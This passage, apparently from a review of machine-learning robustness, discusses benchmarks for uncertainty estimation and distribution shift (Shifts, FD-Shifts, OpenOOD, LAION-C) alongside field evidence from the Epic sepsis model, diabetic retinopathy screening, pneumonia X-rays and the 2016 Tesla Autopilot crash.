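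Scoring accuracy and uncertainty together is therefore reasonable for choosing a model that will work with a person. Averaging over every possible workload is harder to justify, because it includes cases where the person does nearly everything. *Shifts* also reports F1 with 95% of predictions kept, on the assumption that a system shouldn't reject more than 5% of its inputs.

The joint score can also reward good uncertainty estimates in a less accurate model. On the Lausanne brain scans, Malinin and colleagues compared single networks trained with dropout to an ensemble made by running the same networks several times with dropout switched on. The ensemble marked the lesions less accurately (a lesion score of 50.1% against 54.4%) but gave a better indication of where it was wrong (an area under the retention curve of 7.9 against 9.7, where lower is better). The ensemble also used a different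 uncertainty measure, so the improvement may not come from the ensemble alone.

The score assumes that the person making corrections is always right and that all corrections take the same effort. Malinin and colleagues point out a larger gap: the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can use the uncertainty estimates. There is no agreed way to show a doctor the uncertainty of every point in a brain scan without distracting them, or for a ship-routing program to use uncertain estimates of power. Malinin and colleagues also warn that a model can do well on any fixed benchmark by luck, and they put more trust in findings that hold across all the datasets.

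### The conflict between error detection and shift detection

Suppose an ensemble of two networks predicts which of two possible answers is correct. For one input, both networks give each answer a probability of 50%. For another, each network gives a different answer a probability of 99%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so an error detector that uses the ensemble's confidence gives both inputs the same risk score. A shift detector should score them differently, because agreement on 50% suggests an ambiguous input of a familiar kind, while strong disagreement suggests an unfamiliar input.

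*Mutual information* measures this disagreement. If H is the entropy of a prediction, −Σ p ln p, then

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Mutual information is 0 for the first input and 0.64 for the second, close to the maximum of 0.69. *Shifts* compared it with other measures on the weather classes, using ensembles of ten models. Reverse mutual information is a variant that measures disagreement slightly differently.

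| Uncertainty measure | Error detection (area under F1 curve) | Shift detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58.2 | 66.2 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 57.9 | 66.8 |
| Mutual information | 57.0 | 83.4 |
| Reverse mutual information | 56.9 | 83.7 |

Confidence is the best measure for finding errors and the worst for finding shifted data. The two columns have different scales, so the small difference in error detection can't be compared directly with the difference in shift detection. If a prediction counts as acceptable only when it is correct, then at the ensemble's accuracy of 57.3%, a random ranking would score about 48 for error detection and a perfect one about 71. Using reverse mutual information instead of confidence therefore loses about an eighth of the improvement over random. The same conflict between detecting errors and detecting shift appears in the temperature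 task.

In the driving data, uncertainty estimates detected shift little better than chance, with an AUROC between 50.9 and 52.8 on the test set, where 50 is chance. *Shifts* suggests that this is because the future is uncertain in every city, since a car at a junction may turn either way. Yet the same kind of estimate was good at finding errors. The best ensemble's area under the retention curve for path errors was 0.26, compared with 0.54 for a random ranking. In translation, the ensemble's uncertainty detected shifted text well, with an AUROC of 80.1, but reduced the area under the retention curve by only about 5%. This may be partly because the errors were similar in size, which leaves little for any ranking to improve.

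### Retinal scans and referral to a doctor

Earlier work had tested uncertainty by sending doubtful cases to a doctor. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues objected that methods that excelled on a popular set of small datasets often failed in medical or automotive use. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues extended the 2019 benchmark. Networks classify photographs of the retina by whether the patient has at least moderate diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The most uncertain cases go to a doctor, and the researchers score the network on the rest. A *Shifts* retention curve would also include the doctor's cases, counting them as having no error.

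The benchmark has two shifts. For the severity shift, the networks train on scans with at most moderate disease and must recognise severe cases. They did this fairly well, perhaps because severe disease often shows stronger versions of the same signs. Accuracy rose as the networks referred more cases, and a dropout network got every remaining case right after referring about 50% of cases. An ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same.

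For the country shift, the networks train on 35,126 scans from the United States and are tested on 2,929 scans from India, with different patients and equipment. An ordinary network's AUC for ranking diseased scans above healthy ones rose from 87.4% to 92.2% under the shift. But when the network referred the most uncertain half of the Indian scans, its AUC on the rest fell to 80.1%, and at 70% referral it was 55.4%. Developers who checked only the AUC on all the scans would probably think the shift harmless. Referring half the scans lowered the AUC for nine of the twelve methods. Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring patients by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random.

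This is too pessimistic judged by accuracy, which rose for all twelve methods when they referred half the scans. AUC and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the remaining cases are 96 diseased eyes and four healthy ones, all of which the network classifies as diseased. Accuracy is 96%, but the AUC depends entirely on how the four healthy eyes rank against the other 96, so it could easily be 50%. The table shows the error rates for six of the methods. The ensembles each combine three networks, and *variational* networks learn a distribution for each weight, like the SVI networks of Ovadia and colleagues.

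| Method | US error, no referral (%) | US error, half referred (%) | Indian error, no referral (%) | Indian error, half referred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.4 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Dropout | 9.1 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Variational | 14.3 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Dropout ensemble | 8.4 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Variational ensemble | 12.2 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |

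The dropout ensemble was the best of the twelve methods on the American scans, with or without referral. On the Indian scans, referral barely reduced its error rate but halved the variational ensemble's. A hospital in India that chose the dropout ensemble because of the American results would have had nearly twice as many errors in the cases no doctor checks as one that chose the variational ensemble. The difference is many times the standard error over six random seeds, so it is unlikely to be luck. But on the severity shift, most variational methods did worse than an ordinary network.

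### FD-Shifts and detecting failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that uncertainty should be judged by the failures it catches. Many researchers who work on shift detection say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether their method can tell one dataset from another. Such a test rewards a method for accepting a familiar picture that the classifier gets wrong, and penalises it for accepting an unusual picture that the classifier gets right. It is also unclear how blurred a picture must be to count as shifted, whereas one can check whether a prediction is wrong.

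Jaeger and colleagues don't want to use AUROC for error detection alone either, because some methods change the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse may add obvious mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. They therefore recommend the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). If e(r) is the error rate among the most certain share r of the predictions, then

AURC = ∫ e(r) dr, while the area under the retention curve = ∫ r · e(r) dr.

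AURC gives more weight to errors among the most confident predictions. In the example with five predictions, the more accurate model still scores better, but by a smaller margin, with an AURC of 0.60 compared with 0.67 for the model with the perfect ranking.

One of their comparisons shows why they want a joint score. ConfidNet is a network with an extra part that learns to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet beat dropout on AUROC for error detection, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the lower AURC, 67.0 against 72.7 (both multiplied by 1,000), so a system using dropout would make fewer undetected errors on average.

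Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, includes two WILDS datasets, corrupted images and images of new classes. No method beat softmax confidence across this range, although averaging the confidence over several dropout passes sometimes helped. The table compares softmax confidence with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training classes. Both use a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

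| Test data | AURC × 1,000, softmax | AURC × 1,000, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, matched | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| Camelyon17, shifted | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better only on the new classes. Shift-detection methods generally had an advantage when the new classes looked very different from the training data, but mostly not when they looked more similar.

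FD-Shifts also reports that, with the same transformer on Camelyon17, averaging over dropout passes improved the AURC from 0.09 to 0.05 on matched data but worsened it from 62.5 to 304 on shifted data. Results on this dataset vary a lot between training runs, so the exact size of the increase isn't reliable.

Jaeger and colleagues found that, with the usual 32-bit numbers, a computer rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so it can't rank those predictions. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for error detection from 85.9 to 94.9. Some methods that seemed to beat softmax confidence in earlier comparisons may therefore have done so only because of rounding.

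### OpenOOD and detecting new classes

Error detection and shift detection agree on inputs from new classes, because any answer the classifier gives for them is wrong. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on such inputs. "Near" classes resemble the training data or are hard to detect, while "far" classes are easier to detect. Three methods show how much the ranking depends on the dataset. Two of them are KNN, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, and ASH, which trims the network's internal activations before calculating a score.

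| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the three detectors on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't safely choose a detector based on its score on another dataset.

OpenOOD's scores don't show how many errors a detector would catch in use. The ImageNet classifier misclassifies about 24% of the pictures from known classes, and a detector scores higher for accepting these errors. Jaeger and colleagues' objection therefore applies to OpenOOD, although the benchmark is a sensible test for new classes.

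OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted pictures, drawings and other variants of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues found it a significant challenge for all current methods. In this test, a detector should accept a blurred dog as a dog and reject only new classes. In the *Shifts* weather data, by contrast, a good shift detector flags records from snowy climates even if the model predicts them correctly, so a detector that is good by one definition can be poor by the other.

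Another difficulty is that images from two datasets can differ in more than their classes. Zhang and colleagues excluded some popular test sets because obvious image artefacts made detection trivial. The problem seems to persist, judging by the title of *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), which concerns an inflated gain in shift detection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its test from ImageNet's validation set, which should at least reduce differences between sources.

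Researchers still use OpenOOD. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes an extension of it for models that combine images and text, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD alongside two other benchmarks. The 2026 paper searches for new settings on each benchmark because researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural photographs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that better settings can solve the problem. A classifier's uncertainty reflects how unsure it is about which known class is right, not whether the input belongs to any of them. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

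Li, Lu and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those features required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the best features for one test set could make detection worse on another. They conclude that using ordinary classifiers for shift detection is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong as practical advice, since some detectors in OpenOOD have an AUROC above 90% on far classes. But their experiments give good reason to expect trouble with near classes, where a detector may need features the classifier never learned.

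## Evidence from systems in use

The benchmarks discussed so far all use stored data. When a hospital uses a model, doctors react to its alerts, nurses take its input images, and staff decide which patients to record as ill. Field studies include these effects, so they are more realistic than benchmarks, but they make it harder to tell why a model did badly.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's documents and related reports gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely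 used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, and roughly one in eight of those involved sepsis.

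In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes this result to Epic's definition of sepsis, although it looks like a model failing on unfamiliar patients. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so if scores from after the order are counted, it gets credit for cases that a doctor has already spotted.

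Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differ over what sepsis is and when it starts. Much of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 may therefore come from the change in definition, and the model might have scored about as low on Epic's own test patients under the Michigan definition. Measuring the effect of the new hospital would require using the same definition in both places.

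### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It is built from decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Two of the Michigan researchers then joined a larger study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after they had tuned the model and switched it on. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

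| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | AUROC | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 54,420 | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 103,818 | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

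Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the developer's figures held up. The old version, running silently on the same encounters, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four sites used the same written definition of sepsis, so differing definitions can't explain that spread. The new version also passed the timing check, with its AUROC falling by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

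Distribution shift is an unlikely reason for the model's lower score at Michigan than at MetroHealth, because each site had tuned the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues think sepsis is harder to predict when it starts during a hospital stay, in patients with complex illnesses, and Michigan has more such cases. Such a difference in difficulty can easily look like distribution shift, and Koh and colleagues designed their mixed-to-test comparison to tell the two apart.

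The thresholds don't carry over between sites either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. Even with a good AUROC, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours.

### The cost of refusing to answer

Until a patient's blood count is available, the new sepsis model's scores vary so much that Epic recommends discarding them. The study excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, it excluded 30%, and the model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. An alert might have come too late to help many of the excluded patients, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer.

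Refusals caused more visible trouble in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations of clinics that used a Google system to check retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients whose photographs were rejected then had to see a specialist, which could mean a trip to another clinic on another day.

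Poor lighting is a real shift, and the system responded roughly as Malinin and colleagues recommend, by rejecting photographs instead of guessing. This is probably safer than giving a wrong diagnosis. But a retention curve would treat each rejected photograph as a case that an expert had corrected, without counting any harm from the referral, and the benchmark of Band and colleagues likewise assumes that a doctor is available. In a clinic, a referral is worthwhile only if the likely harm from a wrong answer exceeds the harm from the delay, the journey and the chance that the patient never goes. Koh and colleagues' warning about abstention rates also applies, because a rule that rejects few photographs in a well-equipped clinic may reject many in a dark one.

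### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give stronger evidence for shift. They used stored X-rays and no hospital relied on their neural networks, but they could control the training data. The X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the X-rays were recorded as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

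| Training data | AUC, new patients from the training hospitals | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on their combined test set but much lower on either hospital alone. The AUC is calculated over pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs from the combined set, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861.

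A network can follow such a rule because it can distinguish the hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. It could do this partly from a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most other regions also indicated the source. Another network separated X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, so training and testing within one hospital doesn't remove the problem.

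To test whether networks exploit the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, matched test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
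| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The matched score rises by up to 16 points as the hospital becomes a better predictor of pneumonia, but none of the gain carries over to Indiana. The Indiana scores seem to fall, though with only 39 pneumonia cases there, each has a margin of error of about nine points. Because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates, this is good evidence that a spurious correlation in real hospital data can inflate a matched score.

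Pooling data from different hospitals may still be worthwhile. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the margins of error there are wide. The matched test may have identified the right network but greatly overstated how well it would do.

The networks' predicted probabilities fared worse than their rankings. On a calibration plot, a slope of 1 means that the actual frequency of disease rises in step with the predicted probability. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH X-rays and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai X-rays. A network trained on X-rays of which a third show pneumonia will badly overestimate the risk where only 1% do, as in the earlier flu example.

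Part of the difference comes from the labels. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as showing pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were also too ill to walk to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients. The NIH network's fall from 0.750 to 0.695 therefore combines the effects of new scanners, sicker patients and looser labels. The chest X-rays that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used in 2025 had a similar labelling problem.

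### The fatal Tesla crash of 2016

Researchers who study distribution shift often mention a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the speed, drove under a trailer crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. OATML, the Oxford group that helped create the Shifts challenge, used the crash to motivate it. The group's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* attributes the death to a component's failure "to distinguish a trailer from a bright sky" and cites the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

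Weeks after the crash, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation, and doesn't list the bright sky as a cause. It adds that Autopilot's design allowed the car's driver to stop paying attention. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

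The NTSB concluded that the car's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". The car's emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. In NHTSA's track tests, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. None of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their systems to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA found no defect and closed its investigation with the report *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017).

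The light may still have played a part. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem, but the images recovered from the car's camera didn't show the crash, so nobody can check how the scene appeared on camera. A later crash makes the sky look less important. In March 2019 a Tesla using partial automation hit a semitrailer at a junction in Delray Beach, Florida, killing one person. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) puts the time at 6:17 a.m., roughly half an hour before sunrise.

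The Williston crash is a good argument for limiting where a system can operate, but a poor example of a classifier that was confidently wrong about an unusual picture. The crash involved a kind of shift, because the driver was using Autosteer on a road with junctions and Tesla's manual said it was for roads without them. But Tesla knew about this limit in advance, and the car had map data that showed the type of road. NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent such systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for. This is also a way of refusing to answer, but it needs a map rather than an uncertainty estimate. After Tesla had recalled every vehicle with Autopilot, NHTSA found that the system's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances.

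### Limits of field evidence

These cases became well known because the models failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often models fail after a shift. Hospitals have less reason to publish when a model works as promised, companies have little reason to publicise failures, and many health systems never check. Results also vary widely between studies of the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external tests of Epic's first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Citing only the Michigan result of 0.63 would hide this variation.

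The records can also hide failures. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture to look for an infection. If the model and the doctors all missed a case and nobody treated it, the study counted that patient as not having sepsis.

Using a model can also change the labels. An alert may lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later count as proof of sepsis, and the alert is then scored as correct. Only the new version was sending alerts, so this could favour it over the old one. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions without sending alerts, but the hospitals depended on them.

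A silent trial would remove the effect of the alerts. If it also scored the model under both the developer's and the hospital's definitions, and compared it with a model trained on local patients, it could separate the effects of changed labels, harder cases and unfamiliar data. None of the studies here did all of this, and they provide little evidence on whether uncertainty estimates would have helped. Zech and colleagues and the 2026 sepsis study both include calibration plots, but neither tests whether a model's uncertainty was higher for the cases it got wrong.

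## Image benchmarks for models trained on web data

Zech and colleagues chose the X-rays their networks trained on, so they could be sure that the Indiana hospitals were new to the networks. Researchers can rarely be as sure about what is new to a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. A test set is shifted only relative to some training set. ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, is shifted for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it may not be for one trained on the web, which has plenty of drawings.

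### CLIP and the variants of ImageNet

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learns from pictures and their captions. Training adjusts an image network and a text network until each picture's *embedding*, a list of numbers, is close to the embedding of its caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so it doesn't need labelled examples from ImageNet.

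CLIP lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks on variants of ImageNet such as ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes. Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether the captions, the training objective or the training data explained this, and found that the data played the key role. That left open whether CLIP was robust because its training data were varied or because they included pictures like those in the tests.

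Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated the second possibility with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They counted the test pictures that have a near-duplicate in each training set:

| Test set | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M | Near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set |
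|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 0.14% | 2.67% |

By this measure, the drawings are closer to LAION-400M than ImageNet's own photographs are. This makes effective robustness hard to interpret for CLIP. Researchers fit the line to models whose training data matches ImageNet, but ImageNet is somewhat shifted from CLIP's training data. CLIP could lie above the line partly because its ImageNet score is lower than its accuracy on matched data would be.

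### Training without similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity s(t, x) of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings. The similarity of a test picture t to a training set D is the maximum of s(t, x) over all x in D, which is its similarity to its nearest neighbour. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the drawings with a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. This correlation doesn't prove that similar training pictures caused the higher accuracy, since a plain drawing of a common object is both easy to classify and likely to have close neighbours on the web.

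The researchers therefore retrained CLIP after removing pictures from a version of LAION with 199 million pictures and few duplicates. Removing the 50 to 150 million pictures closest to the test set lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million most distant pictures did not lower it. But cuts this large also remove many pictures that are not close matches to the test pictures.

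In their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how similar each test picture was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to it than that. If the closest ImageNet picture to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.60, they would remove a LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.70. Afterwards, no test picture had a closer neighbour in LAION than in ImageNet. CLIP lost some accuracy on some of the test sets but still performed well overall. The researchers conclude that similar training images can't fully explain CLIP's results.

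The rule controls only the nearest neighbour, though. ImageNet may have a single picture with a similarity of 0.60 to the violin, while the reduced LAION may still have thousands between 0.55 and 0.60, many of them drawings.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up from largely the same group, removed all renditions from the training data instead. The researchers built LAION-Natural, a set of about 57 million natural images, and trained CLIP on it. They compared this model with one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, of which an estimated 8% to 14% (roughly 4.5 to 8 million images) are renditions. CLIP did significantly worse on renditions when trained without them, whatever the size of the training set.

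The two results are compatible, because CLIP needs drawings in its training data but not near-copies of the test drawings. This weakens the case that CLIP handles unfamiliar styles. It doesn't fully settle the dispute about diversity, because removing all renditions also makes the training data less varied. A developer who wants to classify drawings has no reason to mind that CLIP trained on drawings, but its score on them doesn't show that it will also cope with a style that is rare on the web.

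### Pretraining and held-out domains

Pretraining creates the same problem for benchmarks such as DomainBed, which hold out an entire domain for testing. Holding out the sketches in PACS removes them only from the final stage of training. If the network starts from weights trained on web images, it may already have learned from millions of sketches. A method could then score best by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, without finding anything that stays the same across the training domains.

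One remedy is to pretrain without the held-out domain, as LAION-Natural makes possible for renditions. This takes a lot of computation. A single run of the fairly small CLIP model in the 2023 experiments took several days on eight A100 processors. The domain must also be clearly defined. Web pictures can usually be sorted into photographs and drawings, but it would be much harder to find every picture that resembles those from a particular wildlife camera.

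Researchers can instead leave the pretraining unchanged and check the training data for images that closely resemble the test images, but they can't do this if a company keeps its model's training data secret. A third approach is to invent a distribution shift that is unlikely to appear on the web.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, took this third approach because ImageNet-C no longer clearly tests unfamiliar corruptions. When they searched LAION for the names of those corruptions and related terms, they easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and pixelated pictures. Their replacement for ImageNet-C has six distortions, each at five intensities:

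- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the cells in a 14-by-14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes.
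- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

LAION-C's pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and show 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. They could easily find ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, models do worse on LAION-C, and its images are further from LAION's on a standard measure of distance (about 70, against 40 for ImageNet-C). The lower accuracy is weak evidence, because a picture can be hard without being unfamiliar. For example, LAION-C's stickers hide about two thirds of the object even at the lowest intensity.

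Another of their experiments separates the two causes better. They took a large vision transformer already trained on web images and ImageNet and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. They wanted to show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them, but the experiment also works much like the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for this transformer before and after the extra training, and for people, GPT-4o and EVA, the model with the highest overall score.

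| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | GPT-4o | Transformer, before | Transformer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
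| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| **Average** | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

The transformer's accuracy on undistorted pictures was 99.8%. The distortions lowered it by about 42 points, and training on distorted pictures recovered about 30 of those points, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the distortions. Stickers are the main exception, since the transformer still got a third of the pictures with stickers wrong after the extra training.

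LAION-C also changes the ranking of models. Two of the smaller transformers have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 85.4% and 85.5%, but score 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. The model that scored 36.4% was pretrained on two billion web images, and the other on a larger version of ImageNet. The models differ in other ways too, so the pretraining data may not explain the gap. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks put roughly one pair of models in six in opposite orders.

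### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to classify it by clicking one of 16 icons. Each classified 600 pictures and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The practice rounds used different distortions from the test, so that students could not get used to the test distortions beforehand.

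Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. EVA averaged 67.5% and the best people 55.2%, but EVA's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions in the table. On the first three, the best person for each distortion beat EVA by about six points on average, though the best model for each roughly matched the best person.

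The averages also depend on how strong the researchers made each distortion. They set the highest intensity where either people or one vision transformer did no better than chance. Different settings or more viewing time could change the size of the gap.

EVA is pretrained to predict hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest could explain why such models recognise covered objects so well. If so, pretraining had prepared EVA to recognise partly hidden objects, even though the stars and stickers themselves were new. Whether a shift is unfamiliar then depends on the training procedure as well as the dataset.

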